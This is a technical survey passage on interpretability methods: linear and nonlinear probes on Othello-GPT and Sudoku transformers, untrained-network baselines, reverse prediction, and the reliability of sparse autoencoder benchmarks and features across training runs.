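Looking at only one end of the frontier gives absurd results. At the accurate end, almost any network that preserves its input does as well as any other, by the argument about mutual information. At the simple end, vectors that record only which word is present do best, because a very simple probe can use little more than the word itself and these vectors supply it in the most convenient form. At every level of probe complexity, either these vectors or fastText's gave higher accuracy than BERT for parts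 of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

Part of the trouble was that the task was too easy, since looking up each word's label in the training data gives the right part of speech for 86% of words in English. Pimentel and colleagues therefore turned to *dependency parsing*, in which the probe has to find which word each word in a sentence depends on. The area for English was then 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, though in Marathi fastText remained slightly ahead. In Othello, identifying a disc's colour is harder than telling occupied squares from empty ones, so it is the task that can distinguish networks.

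The frontier still depends on how one measures complexity. Pimentel and colleagues tried the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, a measure of its overall size) and a probe's ability to memorise shuffled labels. A limit on rank prevents the probe from computing some functions, while a penalty on the norm allows every linear function but makes training favour small weights.

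A similar objection applies to description length. Variational coding needs a prior, which is an assumption made in advance about which weights are likely, and a researcher can make almost any probe look simple by choosing the right prior. Online coding needs no explicit prior, but its result still depends on the probe's design and training method.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether training made the property easier to read. The table gives the highest accuracy at any layer of Othello-GPT. For comparison, a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 53% of the time.

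| Study | Probe | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear, colours | 73.3 | 79.6 |
| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer, colours | 74.6 | 98.3 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | 37.0 | 75.0 for colours, 99.6 for "mine" and "yours" |

In the 2022 results, the probe's hidden layer raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points on the trained network but by 1.3 on the untrained one. If the probe had been working out captures from a record of the moves, it should have had some success on the untrained network too, because that network also preserves the moves. This evidence is not conclusive, because training may have put the moves into a form that a probe can use more easily.

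The untrained figure from 2023 is suspiciously low. It ranges from 33.9% to 37.0% across layers, which is about as accurate as picking one of the three labels at random and well below the score for always answering "empty". Nanda and colleagues also report that choosing the most likely colour for each square at each point in the game, without using the network, gives 61.8%. The probe on the untrained network was probably not fitted properly, so the gap of more than 60 points exaggerates the effect of training.

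Their main result does not depend on this baseline, because the linear probe on the trained network also far outperforms Garg's summary of the moves, which scores 81% with the same labels.

### Linear probes on random features

An untrained network sometimes does better than this. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove that a linear probe can recover almost any reasonably smooth property from random features, if there are enough of them. A random feature is a number that a randomly chosen function computes from the input. A weighted average of many such features can approximate the property, and the expected squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of features.

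According to their theorem, it is enough to have

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

features, where k is the number of quantities to recover, K is the largest value a feature can take, R measures how complicated the quantities are as functions of the input, ε is the acceptable squared error and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With k = 2, K = 1, R = 2 and both ε and δ at 0.1, the formula gives 800 features, which is within the range of real networks.

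The number of random features required, R, probably explains why the untrained Othello-GPT does not benefit. A disc's colour after many captures is a very complicated function of the moves, so R may be far larger than the network's 512 dimensions.

Kutluozen and colleagues checked the prediction in a simulation with a state of two numbers. They passed the state through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small network with one hidden layer. They left one version of the network with its random weights and trained the others so that a linear readout could recover the state. Once the hidden layer had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the state from the random network with an R² close to 1, as accurately as it did from the trained ones.

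To tell the networks apart, they suggest running the prediction backwards. *Reverse prediction* fits a linear function from the state to the activation and measures how much of the activation's variance it explains:

reverse R² = 1 − (squared error in predicting the activation) / (variance of the activation).

If two of the ten numbers in an activation are the state itself and the other eight are unrelated to it, a linear probe recovers the state perfectly, so the ordinary, or forward, R² is 1. But if all ten numbers have equal variance, the state explains only a fifth of the activation's total variance, so the reverse R² is 0.2.

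Their second test, *spectral concentration*, takes the directions in which the activations vary most, using as many directions as the state has dimensions. It gives them equal weight and measures how much of their variation is a linear function of the state. The third test is whether a linear probe still works outside its training conditions. In the simulation, they trained the probe on states near the centre of the range and tested it on those further out. The table gives results for networks with 1,024 units.

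| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² on outer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Trained | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Weight decay* penalises large weights during training. Large weights are needed to read a state from a direction in which activations hardly vary, so the penalty pushes the state into directions with more variance. At this width, reverse prediction separates the random network from the trained ones much more clearly than the other two tests do.

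They then tested DINOv3, an image model, on drawings of people and animals. A linear probe recovered the figures' positions with an average R² of 0.88, but the reverse R² was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy. A low reverse R² is partly inevitable, since a few positions can explain only some of the variation in a high-dimensional activation. In one of the two drawing styles, the reverse R² was 0.21 and the highest possible value was 0.61, so the positions explained about a third of what they could. Probes trained on one drawing style also worked on the other, though less well. Their average correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65, compared with a fall from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy.

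The forward comparison again depended on how well the researchers fitted the probe to the untrained network. The probe's average R² on that network was 0.33 with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights and 0.66 when they chose the penalty by cross-validation.

Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a low score does not mean the network fails to represent the property. They test whether a chosen set of properties linearly dominates the activations, so a property scores low if it lies along a curved surface, is rarely active, or occupies directions with little variance. The network may still use such a property, as Lampinen and colleagues found in a small network. Larger versions of DINOv3 had a higher forward R² than smaller ones but a lower reverse R², presumably because they represent more besides position.

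High scores are not conclusive either, because the tests examine only the activations, not how later layers use them. Kutluozen and colleagues propose applying their tests to the published probes for board states. A low reverse R² for Othello-GPT would mean that much of what the network computes is something other than the board, but it would not undermine the experiments in which editing the network's representation of the board changed its moves.

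### Choosing a test

The tests are not interchangeable, because each deals with a different way in which a probe's accuracy can mislead.

| Worry | Suitable test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised the labels | Random labels for each word or input | The probe may have computed the answer from other information |
| The probe guessed common answers | Shuffled labels, tested on new inputs | The same |
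| The probe computed the answer from its ingredients | A different property computed from the same ingredients | The two properties may not be equally hard to compute |
| The probe needed a lot of data or many units | Description length or the accuracy–complexity frontier | The result depends on the probe's design and the measure of complexity |
| Training the network made no difference | An untrained network with a well-fitted probe | Training may only have made the ingredients easier to read |
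| The state is a small part of what the activations contain | Reverse prediction and spectral concentration | The network may rely on a small part |

None of these methods gives a score above which a probe's result counts as proof. Scores from different tasks are not comparable. On the same layer of ELMo, a selectivity of 26.0 was ordinary for a linear probe on parts of speech, while the bilinear probe's selectivity was only 6.6 on grammatical dependencies. Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 0.05, a reasonable convention with no deeper justification. Researchers who use interventions instead of probes must still decide how complex an alignment map to allow, since an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit.

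Allowing only linear probes would also be arbitrary, because the network itself is nonlinear. Each MLP layer in a transformer applies a linear map, a nonlinear function and another linear map, much like a probe with one hidden layer. The next layer of the network may therefore be able to use information that a linear probe cannot read. A probe with many hidden layers is harder to justify this way, because it may do more computation than the network's remaining layers can.

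## Whether the probe asks about the network's own variables

A probe of any complexity may use labels that don't match the variables the network represents. Linear probes on Othello-GPT performed poorly with the labels "black" and "white" but almost perfectly with "mine" and "yours", although both sets of labels describe the same board.

### Why disc colour defeats a linear probe

Suppose the activation records two numbers, each along its own direction. The first, m, is 1 if a given disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). The second, t, is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Together, m and t determine the disc's colour.

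| Player to move | Owner of the disc | t | m | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Mine | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | Black |

A disc is white when exactly one of the statements "black is to move" and "the disc is mine" is true. This relation is an *exclusive-or*, or XOR, the same pattern as in the earlier four-point example that defeated every linear probe. A linear probe would need a score

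s = am + bt + k

that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, and adding these gives k > 0. The two white rows require −a + b + k < 0 and a − b + k < 0, which together give k < 0. No constant satisfies both conditions, so no choice of weights works, however much data the probe has.

The measured accuracies fit this account. In Nanda and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of linear probes for colour stayed near 75% at every layer after the first, while nonlinear probes kept improving until the last few layers. If 53% of squares are empty, as in Li and colleagues' data, a probe that identified every empty square but chose disc colours at random would score 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5, or 76.5%, which is close to the linear probes' accuracy.

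The derivation assumes that the network stores ownership and turn, and the best evidence for this is in Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. When only black's turns are included, t never changes, so "black" and "mine" mean the same thing. A linear probe trained on those turns alone was nearly perfect, and so was one trained on white's turns. The two probes' directions for black discs were almost exact opposites, so they cancel when a single linear probe is trained on both players' turns. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes read ownership and turn separately and then combined them. If so, the sceptics were right that those probes did some of the computing, but that step was trivial compared with working out the captures.

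### Sudoku by rows, columns and boxes

"Mine" and "yours" still describe one square at a time. In Sudoku, even the single cell may be the wrong unit. For *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million records of a program solving puzzles. Each record lists the starting clues and then the program's placements, including guesses it later took back. The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

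A solved Sudoku contains each digit from 1 to 9 once in every row, column and 3 by 3 box. A digit is a *candidate* for an empty cell if it does not yet appear in that cell's row, column or box. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on the activations just after the last clue, using three kinds of label.

| What the probe predicts | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in a cell | 81 | About 80% |
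| Whether a digit is a candidate for a cell | 729 | 100% |
| Whether a row, column or box contains a digit | 243 | 100% |

The perfect scores came from the middle layers. Someone who tried only the first kind of label might have concluded that the network represents the puzzle poorly.

Knowing what each row, column and box contains is enough to work out a cell's candidates, but not the digit in it. Suppose the clues include a 5 in row 1, column 7, another in row 6, column 1, and a third in row 2, column 2. The first row, the first column and the top-left box then each contain a 5, as they would if the top-left cell held a 5, but that cell must hold some other digit. A probe with access only to the 243 facts could not tell these cases apart.

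Kniazev and Fijalkow got the idea of using rows, columns and boxes from the candidate probes. For a given digit, they compared the directions the probes had learned for different cells. In the sixth layer, the cosine similarity was close to zero for two cells that shared no row, column or box, about 0.33 for two that shared only one of these, and about 0.65 for two that shared a box and also a row or column.

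These are nearly the values one would expect if each cell's direction were a sum,

cell = row + column + box,

of perpendicular vectors of length 1. Such a sum has length √3. The dot product of two sums equals the number of parts they share, n, so their cosine similarity is n/3, which is 0.33 for one shared part and 0.67 for two.

If the network instead stored every clue along a separate direction, a candidate probe would have to add up the directions for all 21 cells in its row, column and box. For two cells in neighbouring boxes but different rows, such as row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 5, these sets of 21 have 6 cells in common. With equal weights, the similarity between the two probes would therefore be about 0.29. The measured average for such pairs was about 0.05, which favours the row, column and box account.

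The perfect scores are weaker evidence of a *learned* world model in the sense defined earlier. Whether row 1 contains a 5 is a linear function of the list of clues, since it is the sum over nine cells of whether a clue puts a 5 there. The digit in each cell is an even simpler linear function of the clues. The study shows that by the fourth layer the network had gathered the facts its rules depend on into a readable form, while some of the simpler facts had become harder to read.

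To test whether the network uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took the first placement after the clues in each of 300 puzzles. They copied the activation's components for the digit being in the row, in the column and in the box from after the placement to before it. If the network uses these directions, it should then stop predicting that placement, because the digit would register as already used. At the most effective layer, the placement's score fell by about 25 from an average of 16.8, and the network's top prediction changed in over 99% of cases.

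The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The top prediction also changed in 95–99% of cases when the edit was made in the earliest layers, where probes could not yet read the rows, columns and boxes reliably. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not report a control with edits of the same size along random directions. At the layers where the edit worked best, about a quarter of the new top predictions were illegal even on the original board, so the edit probably did some damage as well.

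Their tests on attention heads have a better control. One head in the fifth layer attends mainly to the bottom three rows. Replacing its output with its average raised the scores of illegal placements in those rows by 1.69, but slightly lowered them in other rows. Two other heads, one for a group of columns and one for a box, gave similar results.

Cells do matter in the last layer of the same network, where Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that are each active when one particular cell has a single candidate left. Every cell has at least one such neuron. Switching off a cell's neurons lowered the score of the correct digit in that cell by 11.4 but barely changed the score for another cell that also had one candidate left. The best labels for a probe therefore depend on the layer as well as the game.

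This lends some weight to the objection that sparse autoencoders may lack features for single squares in Othello because the network uses other units.

### Directions built from shared parts

In the Sudoku network, the direction for a cell seems to be a sum of simpler parts. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg looked for parts shared between directions in Othello-GPT, where linear probes use 192 directions, three for each square. An ordinary linear probe learns "D5 is mine" and "D5 is yours" as separate directions and doesn't encode that both concern D5.

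They used *tensor products*, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for networks to combine symbols. Each square s has a vector r_s, and each state c has a vector f_c. To *bind* a square to its state, one multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, which gives a table of products, or matrix. The whole board is the sum of these matrices,

B = Σ r_s f_y(s)ᵀ,

where y(s) is the state of square s. To read a square, one multiplies in the other direction:

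score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c.

For example, let D5 have the vector (1, 0) and C4 the vector (0, 1), and let "mine" be (1, 0) and "yours" (0, 1). If D5 is mine and C4 is yours, the rows of B are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score for "D5 is mine" is then 1, and the score for "D5 is yours" is 0. If C4 becomes mine, only the second row changes.

The probe learns a vector for each square, a vector for each state, and a linear map that turns the activation into B. Each final score is still a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so the probe is linear, but its 192 directions must be built from 64 square vectors and 3 state vectors. With 52 numbers in each square vector and 2 in each state vector, it classified 99% of squares correctly using 56,582 parameters, while an ordinary linear probe reached the same accuracy with 98,304.

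Most of that saving is possible without the tensor structure. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so two directions for each square are enough. Using two instead of three would reduce the ordinary probe to 128 × 512, or 65,536 parameters, which leaves a saving of about 14% from the tensor structure. With 64 numbers for each square, the tensor-product probe can reproduce any set of linear directions, as Lee and colleagues point out, so only the smaller versions test whether the directions have that structure.

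Lee and colleagues also checked whether the ordinary probe's weights could be compressed without assuming a structure of squares and states. Truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method, reached only 85% accuracy with about as many parameters as the tensor-product probe, and needed about 50% more to reach 99%. But this method only keeps the compressed weights close to the originals, whereas the tensor-product probe was trained to predict boards. Training a compressed linear probe on boards too would have made the comparison fairer.

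The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence. The labels do not mark which squares are adjacent, yet about 60% of each square vector's nearest neighbours belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. Some of this could come from the games, since neighbouring discs often change colour together. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, made by adding up a random vector for each square's state. Distance explained 24% of the variance when the boards were real and 3% when they were random. The rest of the 54% seems to come from Othello-GPT's activations.

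If this is right, "D5 is mine" need not be one of the network's basic units, even though editing along its direction changes the moves as expected. A method that returns a list of separate directions, as a sparse autoencoder does, would miss what the directions have in common. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself computes tensor products, and they note that their method requires knowing in advance what structure to look for.

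### Variables that are not single directions

Some variables need several directions at once. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models place the days of the week around a circle. If d runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the position is roughly

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

Neither coordinate identifies the day by itself. The first, for instance, is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A position on a circle is irreducible, whereas latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently.

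They found the circles by grouping SAE features that pointed in similar directions and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. They then tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything else in it to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

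A linear probe would not have revealed the circle. If d is the day represented, the probe could score each day k by cos(2π(d − k)/7), which is a weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates and is highest for the correct day. A probe trained on the seven day labels would then classify perfectly and yield seven directions, but it would not show that the model does its arithmetic with an angle. Engels and colleagues accept that the circle is linear in a broader sense, because it lies in a flat plane within the activation space.

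The variable may not be an angle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found a similar shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

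Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Days of the week are discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous quantities such as colour.

A recurrent network can store information in a form that neither linear nor ordinary nonlinear probes can decode. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to receive up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The network updates a single activation after each symbol, so the final activation must hold the whole sequence. Small networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and recorded the symbol's position in the size of the vector along that direction.

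In a simplified version, the first symbol has size 1, the second 0.4 and the third 0.16. The sequence A, B, A becomes

1.16A + 0.4B.

In 1.16A + 0.4B, A has the larger coefficient, so the network outputs A and subtracts 1 × A. This leaves 0.16A + 0.4B, so it outputs B next, and then A. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. A linear probe has trouble because no threshold on the amount of A shows whether A came second. With three positions, the amount is 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56 if A came second, and 0, 0.16, 1 or 1.16 if it did not.

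For networks with 64 numbers in their activation, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, a probe with a hidden layer recovered 4%, and a probe designed to peel off one symbol at a time recovered 97%. A linear probe recovered 89% of sequences from networks of the same size that did not receive their own previous output while repeating, so bad training does not explain the first two probes' failures. The networks without this feedback could not peel off symbols this way and had learned to store them differently.

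### Searching for labels that work

These studies often began with labels or methods that failed and moved on to others that worked. A researcher who tries enough labels will probably find some that a probe can read, whether or not they match the network's own variables. For example, there are seven ways to divide the four rows of the colour table into two groups. If the network stores ownership and turn, a linear probe can read every division except colour, including odd ones such as "a black disc on black's turn" against everything else. Testing the probe on new games would not show that such a label differs from the network's own variables, because the probe would be accurate on those games too.

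*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses an experiment in which linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the exclusive-or of two unrelated facts, such as whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". The model had no obvious use for this combination. One explanation in the discussion is interference, in which the model computes each fact slightly differently when the other is present. One attempt to reproduce the result on another model reached only 75% accuracy, which a probe can get by computing "or" instead. If the effect is real, a probe trained on relabelled data may succeed by reading a by-product of the network's other computations.

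New labels therefore need their own baseline. The "mine" and "yours" labels pass this test, because Garg's summary of the moves does about equally well with either set of labels. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no results for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of their probes' success depends on training.

It also helps if the labels come from evidence other than the probe's score. Nanda got the idea from a neuron in the fifth layer, not from working through a list of labels. The neuron was active for one pattern of colours on odd moves and the reverse pattern on even ones. Before the result was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah also predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation.

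A successful edit does not show that a probe has found the network's own variables, because edits based on different descriptions of the same network can all work. Csordás and colleagues used their size-based method to replace single symbols in the stored sequence, and it worked 87% of the time in networks of size 64, where linear edits almost never worked. It also worked 94% of the time in networks of size 1,024, even though those networks store each position in its own set of directions and linear edits worked on them every time. Someone who had tried only the size-based edit on the large networks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how they store the sequence.

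## Whether sparse autoencoder features beat chance and simple probes

Language models have no board state to check an autoencoder's features against, as models trained on board games do, so researchers rely on indirect scores, such as how well a written description predicts when a feature is active. Interpreting such a score requires knowing how well an autoencoder that had learned very little would do, and whether a simple probe would do the same job better.

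### Recovering planted features

Researchers can test autoencoders against known features by building artificial activations from features they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained autoencoders whose settings matched the data exactly, with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time. For each original feature, they measured the cosine similarity with the closest direction the autoencoder had learned.

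They compared the Top-k design with three others. BatchTopK shares a fixed total of active features across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

When all the planted features were equally common, Top-k recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, but still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any entry in the dictionary. In a more realistic version, the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but Top-k recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

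The result for unequal frequencies is less surprising than it sounds, because the most common 9% of features supply nearly 60% of all feature occurrences, and an autoencoder can explain much of the variance without the rest. This doesn't explain the result for equal frequencies, where no feature matters more than another. A better explanation is that 3,200 directions are a lot for 100 dimensions. Even in a random dictionary, the direction closest to a given activation will usually have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, enough to account for 12% of its squared length. By a rough calculation, picking the closest direction 20 times, each time for what remains of the activation, would account for well over 80%. Explaining 67% of the variance is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right directions.

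The artificial data are harder than real activations in one respect. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 disturb the reading of any one feature by about 0.44 of a typical feature's strength. If a language model with 2,304 dimensions had 160 random directions active, the disturbance would be about 0.26. The three designs' failure on the artificial data does not prove that they fail on language models, but it shows that a design can reconstruct its input well and still fail.

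### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built baselines by preventing part of the autoencoder from learning. They trained each on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, with 73,728 features:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary's directions are random and never change. Only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, can learn.
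- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the *frozen encoder*, each feature responds to a random weighted sum of the activation. Training sets only the threshold for the response and the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

They scored the results on four standard measures, the first of which was the share of variance explained. For interpretability, a language model described a feature from the passages that activated it most, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 new passages activated it. For *sparse probing*, they picked the one feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and trained a classifier on it. Guessing would score 0.5 on both the interpretability and sparse probing tests. For causal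 editing, they copied feature values from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that people there speak French, and the score averaged how well the edit met these two requirements.

The best baselines scored close to the trained autoencoder on interpretability (0.87 against the autoencoder's 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The fuller results for BatchTopK show that different baselines produced these scores.

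| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder does well at probing and badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across three layers in two models, the trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21, and at editing in 20, even though each comparison used only three training runs.

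An autoencoder with a frozen decoder can do well at probing without learning any decoder directions. But its encoder still learns, and both probing and interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, not on the direction it writes. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test of those scores, and the frozen encoder did worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. Some features should still score well, because a random weighted sum of a trained network's activations carries information the network has computed, and among tens of thousands of such sums a few will track any given concept fairly well. This baseline therefore casts doubt on the autoencoder's choice of features, but not on whether the network represents the concept.

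The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6f,

where r is the random start and f is any perpendicular direction of length 1. Training is free to choose f. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size, so a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature would be a great deal of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any direction in this dictionary coming within 0.8 of a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is correct for an arbitrary feature, but it does not rule out hundreds of directions at 0.6. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which still leaves room for a similarity of 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

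An autoencoder that has failed can also get a high editing score. On one layer of Llama-3-8B, a frozen-decoder baseline explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing, but it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. Half of the score rewards leaving other attributes intact, and an edit that changes nothing does that. On that layer, similar editing scores are therefore little evidence that a baseline works as well as a trained autoencoder.

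Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not of the method itself, and this seems right. Most of the baselines can still learn something real, but they score well enough that a researcher can no longer cite a probing accuracy of 0.72 as proof of having found a network's own variables.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Whereas Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary autoencoders on randomised networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had the weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise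 in place of every word.

The untrained versions of the largest model had interpretability scores that overlapped with those of the trained version, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher. Untrained networks can have easily described features even though they cannot produce sensible text, so such features need not reflect anything a network learned.

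The likely reason is that a random network passes on structure that is already in its input. If the input is a sum of two features,

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂,

multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂).

The directions have changed, but the strengths z₁ and z₂ are the same and just as sparse, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues show in small simulations that random nonlinear layers can also preserve this structure and may strengthen it. They do not establish which effect matters most in transformers.

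Features from the trained and random models did differ in what they respond to. The entropy of a feature's activity over different words is zero if the feature is active on a single word. This entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, so the random models' features mostly stood for one word or a few. Such features score well because they are easy to describe.

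An equivalent feature in Othello-GPT would be active whenever the latest move was C5. Anyone could describe it perfectly, but it would not show whether the network tracks captures. Features like this do not raise scores on the board metrics, which is probably why trained and untrained networks scored so differently. Heap and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that concepts in language tend to be rare and tied to particular words, while useful concepts in a board game need not be. They do not claim that autoencoders find no more in trained models than in random ones.

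### How much the benchmark scores can bear

Many of these comparisons turn on differences of a few hundredths. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, can measure differences that small. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the test's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single scores have to differ by about

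3.93 × s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Causal editing, combined score | 0.004 |
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| Causal editing, target attribute only | 0.075 |

By this standard, the gap of 0.03 between the trained autoencoder and the best baseline on sparse probing is too small to detect in a single run, since Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version of the test. The gap of 0.03 in interpretability is probably real. The causal editing test itself adds very little noise, but scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 across autoencoders trained from different seeds, so 0.72 and 0.73 are indistinguishable.

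Chanin also tracked the scores during training. Two of the tests, *targeted probe perturbation* and *spurious correlation removal*, involve switching off the features most associated with a concept and measuring the effect on probes. With 500 features switched off, scores on both tests fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either test.

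The other tests can distinguish very different autoencoders but are less reliable at distinguishing similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably separated the variants. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, which can be good even when an autoencoder has missed the true features. The best of the remaining tests was probing on 113 datasets.

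A test that cannot distinguish between two good autoencoders may also fail to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one, so matching an autoencoder's score on it does not show that a baseline is equally good. This also weakens the case of researchers who cited the same scores as evidence that the features are meaningful.

### Different features from different runs

If autoencoders find a network's own variables, two of them trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the two autoencoders' features to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner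 in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

The two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 features in Pythia-160M and 30% of their 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than Top-k ones, and earlier studies of small dictionaries with that penalty had found that runs shared over 90% of their features.

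Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unshared features were still easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other run, which responded to small groups of letters inside longer words, scored 0.56.

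A feature missing from one run is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the corresponding variable. A feature's presence is also weaker evidence that the network represents that variable, because training could have divided up the same activations differently. Suppose one autoencoder uses the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on for a four-dimensional space. Another could use (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every direction in the second set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the first, so the two dictionaries would share no features, but they would cover the same space and a linear probe would find the same information in either.

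Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur from run to run. If this is right, runs differ mainly in their choice of axes within a subspace, and the subspace is a more plausible candidate for something the network uses than the individual unstable features are.

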